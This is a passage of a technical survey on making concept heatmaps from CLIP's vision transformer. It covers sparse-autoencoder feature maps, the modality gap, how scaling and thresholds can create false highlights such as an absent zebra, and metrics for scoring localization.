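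Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. This is weak support because everyone did the part without heatmaps first and may have improved with practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 also corresponds to a one-sided test.

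## Can learned dictionaries of features give concept maps in the middle layers?

Training a dictionary finds a large set of directions that account for the patch tokens at one layer. Someone then matches those directions to words, whereas a gradient map starts from a phrase and finds what affects its score. The training doesn't use CLIP's final projection, which gives poor readings of the middle layers.

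### From patch tokens to feature maps

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For a patch token $z_i$ at the chosen layer, it computes

$$h_i = \max\big(0,\; W_e(z_i - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat z_i = b_d + \sum_k h_{ik}\, d_k$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ turns the token's 768 numbers into a much longer code $h_i$, and the maximum sets negative entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the token. It has one direction $d_k$ for each entry of the code, and $h_{ik}$ is the amount of that direction in patch $i$. An entry and its direction together make up a feature. Training minimises

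$$\lVert z_i - \hat z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h_i\rVert_1$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards codes with few and small entries. CLIP's own weights stay frozen, and the SAE needs no labels or captions.

For one feature $k$, the 196 values $h_{ik}$ form a map on the 14×14 grid. This map describes only the layer the SAE was trained on, so each layer needs its own SAE.

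This map can differ from a map of dot products with $d_k$ because the directions overlap. Suppose tokens had two entries, with grass along $(0, 1)$ and leashes along $(0.6, 0.8)$. A patch that shows only a leash has a dot product of 0.8 with the grass direction, so it would look like grass on the dot-product map. An encoder row of $(-1.33, 1)$ gives 1 for pure grass and 0 for a pure leash. Real SAEs have many more features than a token has dimensions, so they can't separate all of them exactly and rely on most features being absent from any one patch.

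### Matching features to words

An SAE's features have numbers but no names. If the tokens lie in the joint space, the simplest name for a feature is the word whose text vector is closest to its decoder direction:

$$\mathrm{name}_k = \arg\max_w \cos(d_k, t_w)$$

At a middle layer, $d_k$ lies in the residual stream, so it has to be compared with the residual-stream concept vector $v_t$. This comparison has the same weakness as the direct readout.

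Another way to name a feature is to collect the images in which it is most active and compare their final image vectors with text vectors. This works at any layer, but the name may describe something else in those images. If a feature responds to leashes and its top images all show dogs on leashes, the closest word may well be "dog".

Both methods return a name even when the vocabulary lacks the right one. The name can also be too broad. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. If it responds mainly to fur, its map may be bright on a cat and dark on the dog's nose.

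A user who wants a heatmap for a given phrase has the reverse task, finding the features that match it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this for the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The segmentation model SAM 3 receives the phrase and outlines the object in a set of generated images. Each feature then gets the score

$$\frac{\mu_k(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_k(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

where $\mu_k(c)$ is the feature's average activation inside the outlines of concept $c$, and $\mu_k(\neg c)$ is its average inside the outlines of other objects. A feature that supplies 3% of all activation on dogs and 0.5% on other objects scores 0.025. A binary search then looks for the smallest set of top features, up to 64, from which a linear classifier can separate patches inside the outline from patches outside it almost as well as from all features.

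This procedure doesn't require an image generator, so it could also work on CLIP's patch tokens, though Baker did not try this. The classifier's weights would combine several feature maps into one "dog" map. SAM 3 would be needed only to choose the features, and CLIP and the SAE would then be enough to produce maps for new pictures.

### What the features respond to at different depths

PatchSAE is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the patch and CLS tokens after layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained it on ImageNet in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. It has 49,152 features, of which about 149 are active on an average token. Some features respond to one kind of object, others to a colour or an image style, and one to the printed word "MILK". One feature was active on the hen in each of two photographs with different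 backgrounds.

To test whether CLIP uses the features, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's tokens with the SAE's reconstruction. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the dictionary misses some content that CLIP uses, and no feature's map shows that content. Removing the features most often active for an image's class reduced accuracy sharply. Removing random features did little, but this comparison is weak because 100 random features would include, on average, fewer than one active on a given token. Removing features common across all classes also had little effect, which is better evidence that the class-specific ones matter.

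Lim and colleagues also trained SAEs on layers 2, 5 and 8. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top features at layer 11 represented the bridge, while those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The top features at layer 2 were hard to interpret.

In *VisualScratchpad*, a tool for inspecting vision-language models, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) use dictionaries of 32,768 features at six depths of the 24-layer CLIP ViT-L/14. They describe a progression from colours and simple textures in early layers, through objects in the middle, to whole scenes in late layers. They chose the nineteenth layer for their case studies because its features matched objects best. This model's patch tokens also do best at tracking and segmentation at about that depth. The progression is based on example images, so its boundaries are approximate.

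These case studies also show that a concept can be spread over several features. If the user removes one feature, the concept may remain in another, so the tool groups features that are active for the same words of a model's answer. For an underwater photograph, removing any one of four groups deleted only that group's topic from the caption. A map from a single feature may therefore show only part of what the layer contains about a dog.

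### What changes under intervention

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each patch token activated 300 to 700 features, far more than the 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2. ViT-B/32's patches are 32 pixels wide, so each feature map has only 7×7 squares.

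They set one feature to a high value at every patch and recorded which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched more strongly to the image. These words are another way to name the feature, and they reflect the effect of the later layers. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features concentrated the change on few enough words to count as steerable. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single concept. Steering a quarter of the features reached about 550 of the words, while steering a quarter of the layer's original 768 dimensions reached about 50. Similar shares of the features and dimensions were steerable, so the SAE's advantage comes mostly from having 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions.

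Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features tied to misleading cues. They selected features that were more active on images with a cue than on images without it, then set them to zero. The paper numbers layers from 0, so its layers 7 and 8 are the eighth and ninth.

| Task | Cue removed | Best layer, counted from 1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | Blond hair | 8 and 9 | 77.8% | 81.1% |
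| Waterbirds, worst group | Background | 3 | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Written words on objects, one of three test sets | Text in the image | 12, the only one tested | 54% | 79% |

The Waterbirds gain is much smaller than the 25 points that Gandelsman and colleagues got by removing attention heads in ViT-L/14, although the models differ. When Joseph and colleagues let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%, accuracy in the worst group reached 36.6%, with the best result at the sixth layer. Background content seems hard to isolate with a few features at one layer.

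Both kinds of intervention show that a feature affects CLIP's output, but they edit all patches at once, so they don't test whether the feature's map highlights the right part of the image.

### Spatial concepts from refined final-layer patches

*CFM* (Concept Foundation Model; Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, January 2026) builds a dictionary for locating concepts. It starts from the last block's value vectors in CLIP ViT-B/16, as MaskCLIP does. It averages them over patches that DINO's features would group together, using a small convolutional layer that approximates DINO's similarities. An SAE then encodes each patch with about 12 active features out of 8,192.

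The SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct each token several times, from larger and larger groups of features:

$$L = \sum_j \big\lVert \hat z_i^{(1:l_j)} - z_i \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_i^{(1:l_j)}$ uses only the first $l_j$ features. The first group has to capture broad content such as "turtle", and later groups add detail.

This causes a naming problem, because the direction of a fine feature contains only what the broad features left out. Suppose "turtle" lies along $(1, 0)$ and the extra content of a leatherback turtle along $(0, 1)$. If the text vector for "leather" is $(0, 1)$ and the one for "leatherback turtle" is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the fine feature has a similarity of 1 with "leather" and only 0.6 with the correct name. Before comparing a feature with text, CFM adds the directions of its parents, which are the broader features that are nearly always active on the patches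 where it is active. In this example the sum is $(1, 1)$, which matches "leatherback turtle" at 0.99 and "leather" at 0.71.

CFM's maps fit labelled regions better than PatchSAE's. For each labelled region in a COCO-Stuff image, Wittenmayer and colleagues found the feature whose map overlapped it most. The average overlap was 44.5 for CFM and 34.6 for PatchSAE. They used the region's outline to choose the feature, and could choose a different one for each image. When one feature had to match a label across all images, CFM's score was 13.1. That is closer to the result of using a single "dog" feature on every image, although the score also counts images where the feature is active without the labelled object.

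Combining features works much better. Comparing the reconstructed patch vectors with text gave an average of 41.3 mIoU over eight segmentation benchmarks, almost the same as the 41.4 of CLIP-DINOiser, the method that supplies the smoothed patches. The dictionary therefore loses very little of the text match, and it splits each patch's match into named parts:

$$\langle t, \hat z_i\rangle = \langle t, b_d\rangle + \sum_k h_{ik}\,\langle t, d_k\rangle$$

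If a patch matches "car", the terms can show whether a wheel feature or a road feature is responsible.

CFM doesn't provide access to the middle layers, and its good outlines depend partly on DINO's grouping. It also differs from PatchSAE in its layer, training images and type of SAE, so the comparison doesn't show which change improved the maps.

### When the bright patch is not the location

Outlier tokens can carry information about the whole image, so if a feature is active on one, its map may be bright far from anything the feature describes. In April 2026, Ro and colleagues proposed a test for this that measures a feature's information scope, or how much of the image it draws on.

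They enlarge a picture by one patch in each direction and cut out two crops, the second shifted diagonally by exactly one patch. In ViT-B/16 the crops share a 13×13 grid of patches with identical pixels. Only the patches' positions and a thin strip of surroundings change. A local feature should stay on the same pixels. The contextual dependency score (CDS) measures how far the feature's activation moves:

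$$\mathrm{CDS}_k = \frac{1}{5 \cdot 13\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{k,1}^{(m)}, M_{k,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

$M_{k,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{k,2}^{(m)}$ are the feature's maps for the two crops of image $m$, each scaled to sum to one, and the average covers the feature's five top images. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance the activation must travel to turn one map into the other. A feature whose single bright spot moves by 5 patches scores 5/18.4 = 0.27. Ro and colleagues set the boundary between local and global features at 0.14 for this model, a movement of about 2.6 patches.

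By this measure, 7,247 of 24,576 features in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 are global. Their combined activation averages 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other patches. Removing the global features changed the mIoU of linear segmentation on ADE20K only from 25.9 to 26.0, while removing the local features reduced it to 11.7. Global and local features are less distinct in the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, where local features are also strongly active on outlier tokens.

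A global feature can correctly indicate that a picture contains a party, but its brightest patch shouldn't be taken as the party's location. A map needs a low score to be read as a location, but a low score isn't enough. For example, a feature that is always active on the grass beside a dog would move with the pixels and count as local.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) address that case by tracing an activation back to the input patches that caused it. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the tracing pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They checked the tracing by adding patches to a blank image. Patches that ranked high in the tracing restored a feature's activation better than the patches where the feature had been most active.

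They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. Features active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. They made these judgements by hand, but the results fit the earlier evidence that patch tokens lose local content late in the network. Feature maps from the middle layers are therefore more reliable for locating concepts than those from the last few.

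### Compared with a single text vector

A text vector gives one map for "dog", while a learned dictionary can have separate features for a dog's nose, its fur and the colours of its coat. Users can also discover concepts they wouldn't have thought to type. Training fits the dictionary's directions to the chosen layer, even one in the middle of the network.

Training a dictionary takes substantial compute. PatchSAE's two matrices contain about 75 million weights, nearly as many as the image encoder, and cover only one layer. A dictionary may also lack the concept a user wants. If no feature corresponds to "leash", the dictionary can't produce a map for it, whereas a text vector always gives a map, even if it's a poor one.

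Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different random starting points in each of several settings and paired their features by decoder direction. Removing either feature in a pair should change the encoder's output in nearly the same way. This held for 41% of pairs in layer 11 of SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP, but only 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2. Allowing up to eight features to substitute for one barely helped, so the mismatch isn't due only to one run splitting a feature that another keeps whole.

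Two features can have the same decoder direction but be active on different patches, so matching directions don't guarantee matching maps. Li also tried to check whether features keep their names between runs, but could name too few of them with the available object labels to tell. In layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary from 6,144 to 3,072 features raised the share of matching pairs from 41% to 70%. Smaller dictionaries may therefore be more repeatable, but they have less room for the fine parts that make a dictionary worth training.

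## How do patch scores become a heatmap?

Text vectors, gradients and learned dictionaries all produce 196 numbers per concept. To turn these into a picture, software assigns each number a brightness and usually enlarges the grid. How it does this can change what a reader concludes, and can even make it look as if the photograph contains an object that isn't there.

### An absent zebra

Suppose a photograph of a dog on grass had only four patches. Patch 1 shows the dog, patch 2 shows the dog's edge, and patches 3 and 4 show grass. These are invented cosine similarities for three prompts:

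| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| "grass" | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| "zebra" | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.170 |

Min–max scaling stretches each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde s_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

Li and colleagues scale CLIP Surgery's maps this way. Another option is to subtract one prompt's map from another's. A third is to apply a softmax across the prompts at each patch, here after multiplying the similarities by 50.

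| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", min–max | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| "grass", min–max | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "zebra", min–max | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| "dog" minus "grass" | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| "dog", softmax | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| "grass", softmax | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| "zebra", softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

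The raw "zebra" scores differ by only 0.003, but min–max scaling stretches them across the full colour range, with the brightest patch on the dog. A reader who sees only the colours can't distinguish this map from a real detection.

Subtraction avoids the problem if the colour scale starts at zero, because "zebra" minus "grass" is negative at every patch. The softmax also keeps "zebra" dark, at 0.07 or less, but its values depend on the list of prompts and on the multiplier. Without "grass", the softmax divides patch 3 between "dog" and "zebra" only, and the patch's "dog" score rises from 0.11 to 0.75. With a multiplier of 100, which corresponds to CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the "dog" score of patch 2 rises from 0.58 to 0.72.

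### Why raw similarities are so close together

Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described the modality gap between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors in *Mind the Gap* (2022). For 5,000 captioned photographs, the average image vector was 0.82 from the average text vector, where each individual vector has length 1. Each group also fills only a narrow cone. The cosine similarity averaged 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, whereas random directions would average about zero.

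These numbers are enough to estimate how well an image matches an unrelated caption. Let $a$ be the average image vector and $b$ the average text vector. In a large sample, $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is almost exactly the average similarity between two images, and $\lVert b\rVert^2$ the average similarity between two captions. Since $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$, the average similarity between an image and a caption is

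$$a \cdot b \approx \frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15$$

This assumes all three figures describe the same final vectors. If they do, unrelated pairs score about 0.15, and a good match at 0.25 is only 0.1 higher.

The same calculation works for patches. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, measured average similarities of 0.274 between patch tokens and 0.625 between text tokens in SigLIP, with a gap of 0.918. The formula predicts an average patch–text similarity of 0.028, matching Puścian's measurement. Raw scores from different models are therefore not comparable.

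Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the two encoders' random starting weights, which put their outputs in different cones, and to the contrastive loss, which keeps them apart. When they moved CLIP's image and text vectors closer together, the loss went up. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered views of the same handwritten digits. A gap still opened at low temperatures, which showed that different starting weights aren't necessary to produce one.

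CLIP's low temperature also explains why matches score only slightly above the baseline. Even a small lead in similarity gives a match nearly all of the softmax probability, so widening the gap would barely reduce the loss.

### Removing what all prompts share

Now let $a$ be the average patch vector, and write patch $i$ as $r_i = a + e_i$ and the text vector for concept $c$ as $t_c = b + d_c$. With all vectors scaled to length one beforehand, the similarity has four parts:

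$$r_i \cdot t_c = a\cdot b + e_i\cdot b + a\cdot d_c + e_i\cdot d_c$$

The first part is the same for every patch and concept. The second varies between patches but has the same pattern on every map, so a patch that resembles text in general is bright for "dog", "grass" and "zebra" alike. The third raises or lowers a concept's whole map. Only the fourth depends on how well a given patch matches a given concept.

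Subtracting the average map over many prompts, as Gandelsman and colleagues did with the ImageNet classes, removes the first two parts. In the four-patch example, subtracting the average of the three maps leaves "dog" at 0.040, 0.017, −0.006 and 0.003, while "zebra" is between −0.029 and −0.024 on all four patches. Min–max scaling after the subtraction would again produce a false highlight for "zebra", this time on patch 2.

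The heatmap depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over animal names contains what animals have in common, so subtracting it may darken the dog's legs and fur and leave only what sets dogs apart from other animals. Subtracting an average over varied objects and scenes keeps more of the dog.

**Feature subtraction in CLIP Surgery.** Li and colleagues multiply each patch vector by each text vector entry by entry, subtract a weighted average of these products over all prompts, and then add up the entries. Because the last step is a plain sum, this is the same as subtracting a weighted average map:

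$$S_{ic} = s_{ic} - \sum_k p_k\, s_{ik}, \qquad p_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\big(2\cos(v, t_k)\big)$$

The weights $p_k$ are only slightly larger for prompts that better match the whole image. If the image vector's similarities to "dog", "grass" and "zebra" were 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17, the weights would be 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. This probably explains why varying the factor 2 between 1 and 10 changed the contrast by only 0.12 points on COCO.

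With a single prompt there is nothing to average, so Li and colleagues subtract the map for an empty string instead. They found that maps for real labels look much like the empty-string map, which is good evidence that many bright spots have little to do with the concept. On Pascal Context, feature subtraction raised the mIoU of CLIP Surgery's maps from 43.5 to 46.3. Subtraction alone doesn't correct the reversal of object and background (Li et al., 2025, the journal version). It also can't change which label scores highest at a patch, because it lowers every prompt's score there by the same amount.

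**Centring the features.** Canizales and colleagues correct for the modality gap by subtracting each modality's average vector. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) uses the same correction, which improves searches of collections that mix pictures and text. For a patch map, subtracting the averages would leave only $e_i \cdot d_c$, provided the program doesn't rescale the vectors afterwards.

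If we compute the average $a$ from the photograph's own patches, every map averages exactly zero, so we can no longer tell when "zebra" scores low across the whole picture. Averaging over patches from many other photographs preserves this information.

Closing the gap is not the same as centring. Suppose a program moves the two groups towards each other by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap $g = a - b$. The score becomes

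$$(r_i - \alpha g)\cdot(t_c + \alpha g) = r_i\cdot t_c + \alpha\, r_i\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The second term adds the same pattern to every map, and the third raises some concepts' maps above others. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ removes the gap but gives all vectors the shared component $(a+b)/2$.

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested this shift on ten image classification datasets. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the classes that the third term favours tended to receive more of the predictions (average rank correlation 0.74), and many correct predictions became wrong. Centring removed almost all of the dependence on $\alpha$, but its effect on the original accuracy varied by dataset. Because these tests used whole images, they give a reason to check centring on patches but don't show that it fails there.

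Puścian's SigLIP measurements also show how much a shared component can inflate the similarity between patches and their matching phrases. Fitting a rotation to align them raised their average similarity to 0.506. Removing the two strongest directions reduced the gap from 0.918 to 0.085, and the same fitting procedure then reached an average similarity of only 0.206.

**Neutral phrases.** *LERF* (2023), a method that stores CLIP vectors in a 3D model of a scene, compares each query with a few phrases that could describe anything. *SparseLGS* (2024) gives the formula for a score of this kind:

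$$\mathrm{rel}_i = \min_k \frac{\exp(r_i\cdot t)}{\exp(r_i\cdot t) + \exp(r_i\cdot n_k)}$$

Here the $n_k$ are the text vectors for the neutral phrases "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture". The score exceeds 0.5 only if the patch matches the query better than it matches any of these four. LERF's colour scale starts at 50%, so if the neutral phrases scored 0.18 on every patch in the example, the "zebra" map would stay dark. However, the scale ends at the highest score for each query, so a concept that scores barely above the neutral phrases still reaches full brightness.

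*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* combines several of these steps. It divides each patch's concept scores by the largest absolute score at that patch, subtracts their average, and sets negative results to zero. This leaves "zebra" blank in the example. But the division removes information about how strongly each patch matched any concept, so a patch with only weak scores can end up as bright as one with strong scores.

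### Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns a graded map into a region. Li and colleagues use a fixed threshold to choose points for the segmentation model SAM. They label every point above 0.8 on the min–max map as part of the object, and the same number of lowest-scoring points as background.

On a min–max map, a fixed threshold always marks at least one patch, because the top patch is always scaled to 1. In the four-patch example, a threshold of 0.5 marks patch 1 for "dog", patches 3 and 4 for "grass", and patches 1 and 4 for "zebra", even though the image contains no zebra. A single outlier token can also change which patches are marked. If a fifth patch had a raw score of 0.34 for "dog", patch 1's scaled value would drop from 1.00 to 0.33, below the threshold.

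A user with labelled images can instead tune a threshold on unscaled scores, or on scores after subtraction. The map can then be empty, as it should be for the zebra. But the threshold may not suit another prompt, layer or model, and benchmarks differ in how they set it.

**Fitting a threshold to each map.** *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) introduces TCLIP, which needs no labels. For each of 25 shifted copies of the image, TCLIP compares the final-layer patch tokens with the final state of a single word's token in the text encoder. It then realigns the resulting maps and takes a trimmed mean at each pixel, which ignores the most extreme values.

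TCLIP then fits a mixture of two bell curves to the scores, one for the concept and one for the background, and places the threshold where the curves cross. If the curves had the same height and width and were centred at 0.19 and 0.23, the threshold would be 0.21. TCLIP sets scores below the threshold to the map's minimum and blurs the result slightly. The method assumes that the scores form two groups. It can fit two curves to the "zebra" scores as well, so finding a threshold doesn't show that a zebra is present.

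With ViT-B/32, the brightest point in TCLIP's heatmap falls on the object in 77.5% of ImageNet-S images, compared with 57.5% for CLIP Surgery. Khan and Lee call this the best result so far, but their comparison omits Grad-ECLIP, which reached 89.0% with ViT-B/16 in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

The 77.5% is surprisingly high for final-layer patch tokens. When Liu and colleagues tested these tokens in ViT-B/16 on COCO, the brightest patch fell inside the object's box only 19.9% of the time. The threshold can't explain the difference, because it doesn't change which point is brightest. The single-word text tokens or the shifted copies may be responsible, but Khan and Lee don't test these steps separately. In *Text-Image Global Contrastive Alignment and Token-Patch Local Alignment*, Xiao (2025) warns that word-by-word maps are only a heuristic, since CLIP's training compares whole texts with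 whole images.

### How much the brightest patches can tell

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied how well patch scores separate patches that show a concept from patches that don't. In the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. But most images with the concept had at least one patch above that threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call such patches SuperActivators.

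They then tried to detect whether an image contained a concept. On COCO, using only the highest patch score gave an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for averaging all patches and 0.69 for asking the model directly. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of scores on labelled patches passed the threshold.

That percentage applies to the concept's scores across a whole dataset. Taking the top 10% of patches in each image would be a mistake, because it would select patches for "zebra" even in images without zebras.

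Goldberg and colleagues explain the strong tail with a simplified attention head that both reads and writes the concept's direction. If $s_i$ is token $i$'s concept score, the head updates it as

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j)\, s_j$$

If one token has a score of 2, another has a score of 1 and 40 have a score of 0, then one update with $\lambda = \gamma = 1$ changes the scores to about 3.14, 1.35 and 0.07. The first token's lead over the second grows from 1 to 1.79, while the second token's lead over the rest grows from 1 to 1.28. The highest-scoring token gains most because it attends most strongly to tokens with high scores, including itself. After many layers this advantage levels off, since the high-scoring tokens all end up attending to the same token.

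A very bright patch is therefore good evidence that the concept is present, but a dim patch is only weak evidence that it is absent. If a dog covers 40 patches and a tenth of them pass the threshold, the map shows about four dots, which is enough to detect the dog but not to outline it.

To locate the concept more fully, Goldberg and colleagues average the SuperActivators in an image and measure which parts of the image contribute to similarity with that average. With Llama on COCO, all nine attribution methods they tried matched the labelled regions at least as well with this average as with the original concept vector. The study also covers CLIP ViT-L/14, but its concept vectors come from labelled examples, clusters or sparse autoencoders. It is still unknown whether text vectors have an equally reliable tail.

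### From a coarse grid to a full-size picture

CLIP ViT-B/16 has position vectors for a 14×14 grid of patches. A 448-pixel input produces a 28×28 grid, so the program interpolates between neighbouring vectors on the original grid to turn 196 vectors into 784. The CLS token keeps its own position vector. Each patch now covers a quarter as much of the scene, which makes the heatmap finer. But CLIP was not trained on grids of this size, and attention spreads over four times as many patch tokens.

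Processing the picture in overlapping sliding windows keeps the grid smaller. *ProxyCLIP* (2024) uses windows 336 pixels wide and moves them 112 pixels at a time, so a pixel far from the edges falls in nine windows. Any min–max scaling should happen after the windows are combined, because otherwise a window that shows only lawn would get its own full-strength "dog" patch. Each window also leaves out the rest of the scene, so a close-up of brown fur might match "carpet".

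Enlarging the finished map, by contrast, adds no new measurements. Bilinear enlargement gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest patch scores. If neighbouring patches score 0.24 and 0.21, the pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.225. The encoder still supplied only one number per 16×16-pixel patch, even though the smooth result can appear to follow the dog's outline. If the photograph was 1,792 pixels wide before resizing to 224, each patch spans 128 pixels of the original's width. Enlarging the map cannot recover the exact edge of an ear or a thin leash inside a patch.

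The order of steps also affects where the borders fall. *ITACLIP* (2024) describes enlarging the similarity maps first and then choosing the best label for each pixel, while *ProxyCLIP* labels the patches first. Suppose patches 2 and 3 of the example are neighbours, with centres 16 pixels apart. Labelling first puts the border between dog and grass halfway, 8 pixels from the centre of patch 2. Enlarging first puts it where the two interpolated scores are equal, 3.2 pixels from that centre.

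Shifted copies of the image, like those in TCLIP, do provide some new information. A shift of half a patch changes which pixels are grouped into each patch, so the combined map samples the scene at more positions. Each score still describes a whole patch, so the map remains blurred at about that scale.

A median filter can also remove isolated bright patches. It replaces each score with the median of the 3×3 block around it. A peak of 0.34 surrounded by scores of 0.19 and 0.20 disappears, whereas a simple average would spread part of it to the neighbours. The filter has to run before min–max scaling, because otherwise the peak compresses the other scores into a narrower range. The filter also removes real objects that cover a single patch and lines one patch wide, such as a leash. If the peak comes from an outlier token, correcting the token is safer than filtering the map.

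### What to report with a heatmap

A published heatmap should come with the details needed to reproduce it, including the model, the input size and the enlargement method. It should also show the raw minimum and maximum beside the colour bar. For the zebra map, readers would see from the printed range of 0.168 to 0.171 that the bright patch means almost nothing.

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
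| Layer | Which block the features come from, and whether from its input, attention output or final output |
| Readout | How a feature becomes a score, including any changes to CLIP's attention |
| Prompts | The exact wording, and how the program combines templates |
| Reference set | The prompts or images used for any subtraction, centring or softmax, and the softmax multiplier |
| Scaling | The formula, and whether it applies to one map, one image or a whole dataset |
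| Threshold | The value, how the researchers chose it, and on which images |

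## How well do the heatmaps find the right place?

A colour scale can make a poor heatmap look convincing, so researchers test heatmaps on large sets of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Which method does best depends on how they score the match between heatmap and outline. Zhao and colleagues scored the same heatmaps on five metrics, using ImageNet images. CLIP Surgery came first in pixel accuracy and mask overlap, and Grad-ECLIP came first in the other three.

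### Seven measures on one small map

Suppose a picture has ten patches, three of a dog and seven of grass, and the "dog" map gives them these scores:

| | Dog patches | Grass patches |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the map marks two dog patches and one grass patch. That gives two true positives (TP), one false positive (FP), one false negative (FN) and six true negatives (TN). Real tests count pixels in the same way. **Pixel accuracy** is the share of correct decisions:

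$$\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

Dark background pixels count as much toward this metric as bright object pixels, so a blank map scores 0.7 here and would score 0.98 if the dog covered 2% of the picture.

**Intersection over union (IoU)** ignores the true negatives:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

A blank map now scores zero, but the IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.2 raises the IoU to 0.75, and raising it to 0.8 lowers the IoU to 0.33. Tuning the threshold on the test images can therefore raise the score without improving the map.

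**Mean IoU (mIoU)** averages the IoU over $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{IoU}_c$$

When a picture has only one labelled object, tests often count the background as a second class. In the example, the background's IoU is 6/8, so the mIoU is 0.625. Even a blank map gets 0.35. Counting the background probably explains much of the large gap between two published results for the gradient method of Chefer and colleagues, which scores 47.5 mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation in the LeGrad paper but 8.9 mask IoU in Zhao and colleagues' test. The two tests also use different images and thresholds.

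**Average precision (AP)** avoids choosing a threshold. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, recommend it because the best threshold depends on the model and the data. As the threshold falls, precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object that the map has marked:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k \mathrm{Prec}_k\,(\mathrm{Rec}_k - \mathrm{Rec}_{k-1})$$

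The dog patches rank first, second and fourth, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. When there are many pixels, random scores give an AP close to the object's share of the picture, so the baseline is much lower for small objects. Rescaling a single map doesn't change its AP. But Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all pictures in a class, so the scaling of each map can change their AP.

**Pointing accuracy** is the share of $N$ pictures in which the highest-scoring point lies inside the object's mask $M$:

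$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_i s_i^{(n)} \in M^{(n)}\big]$$

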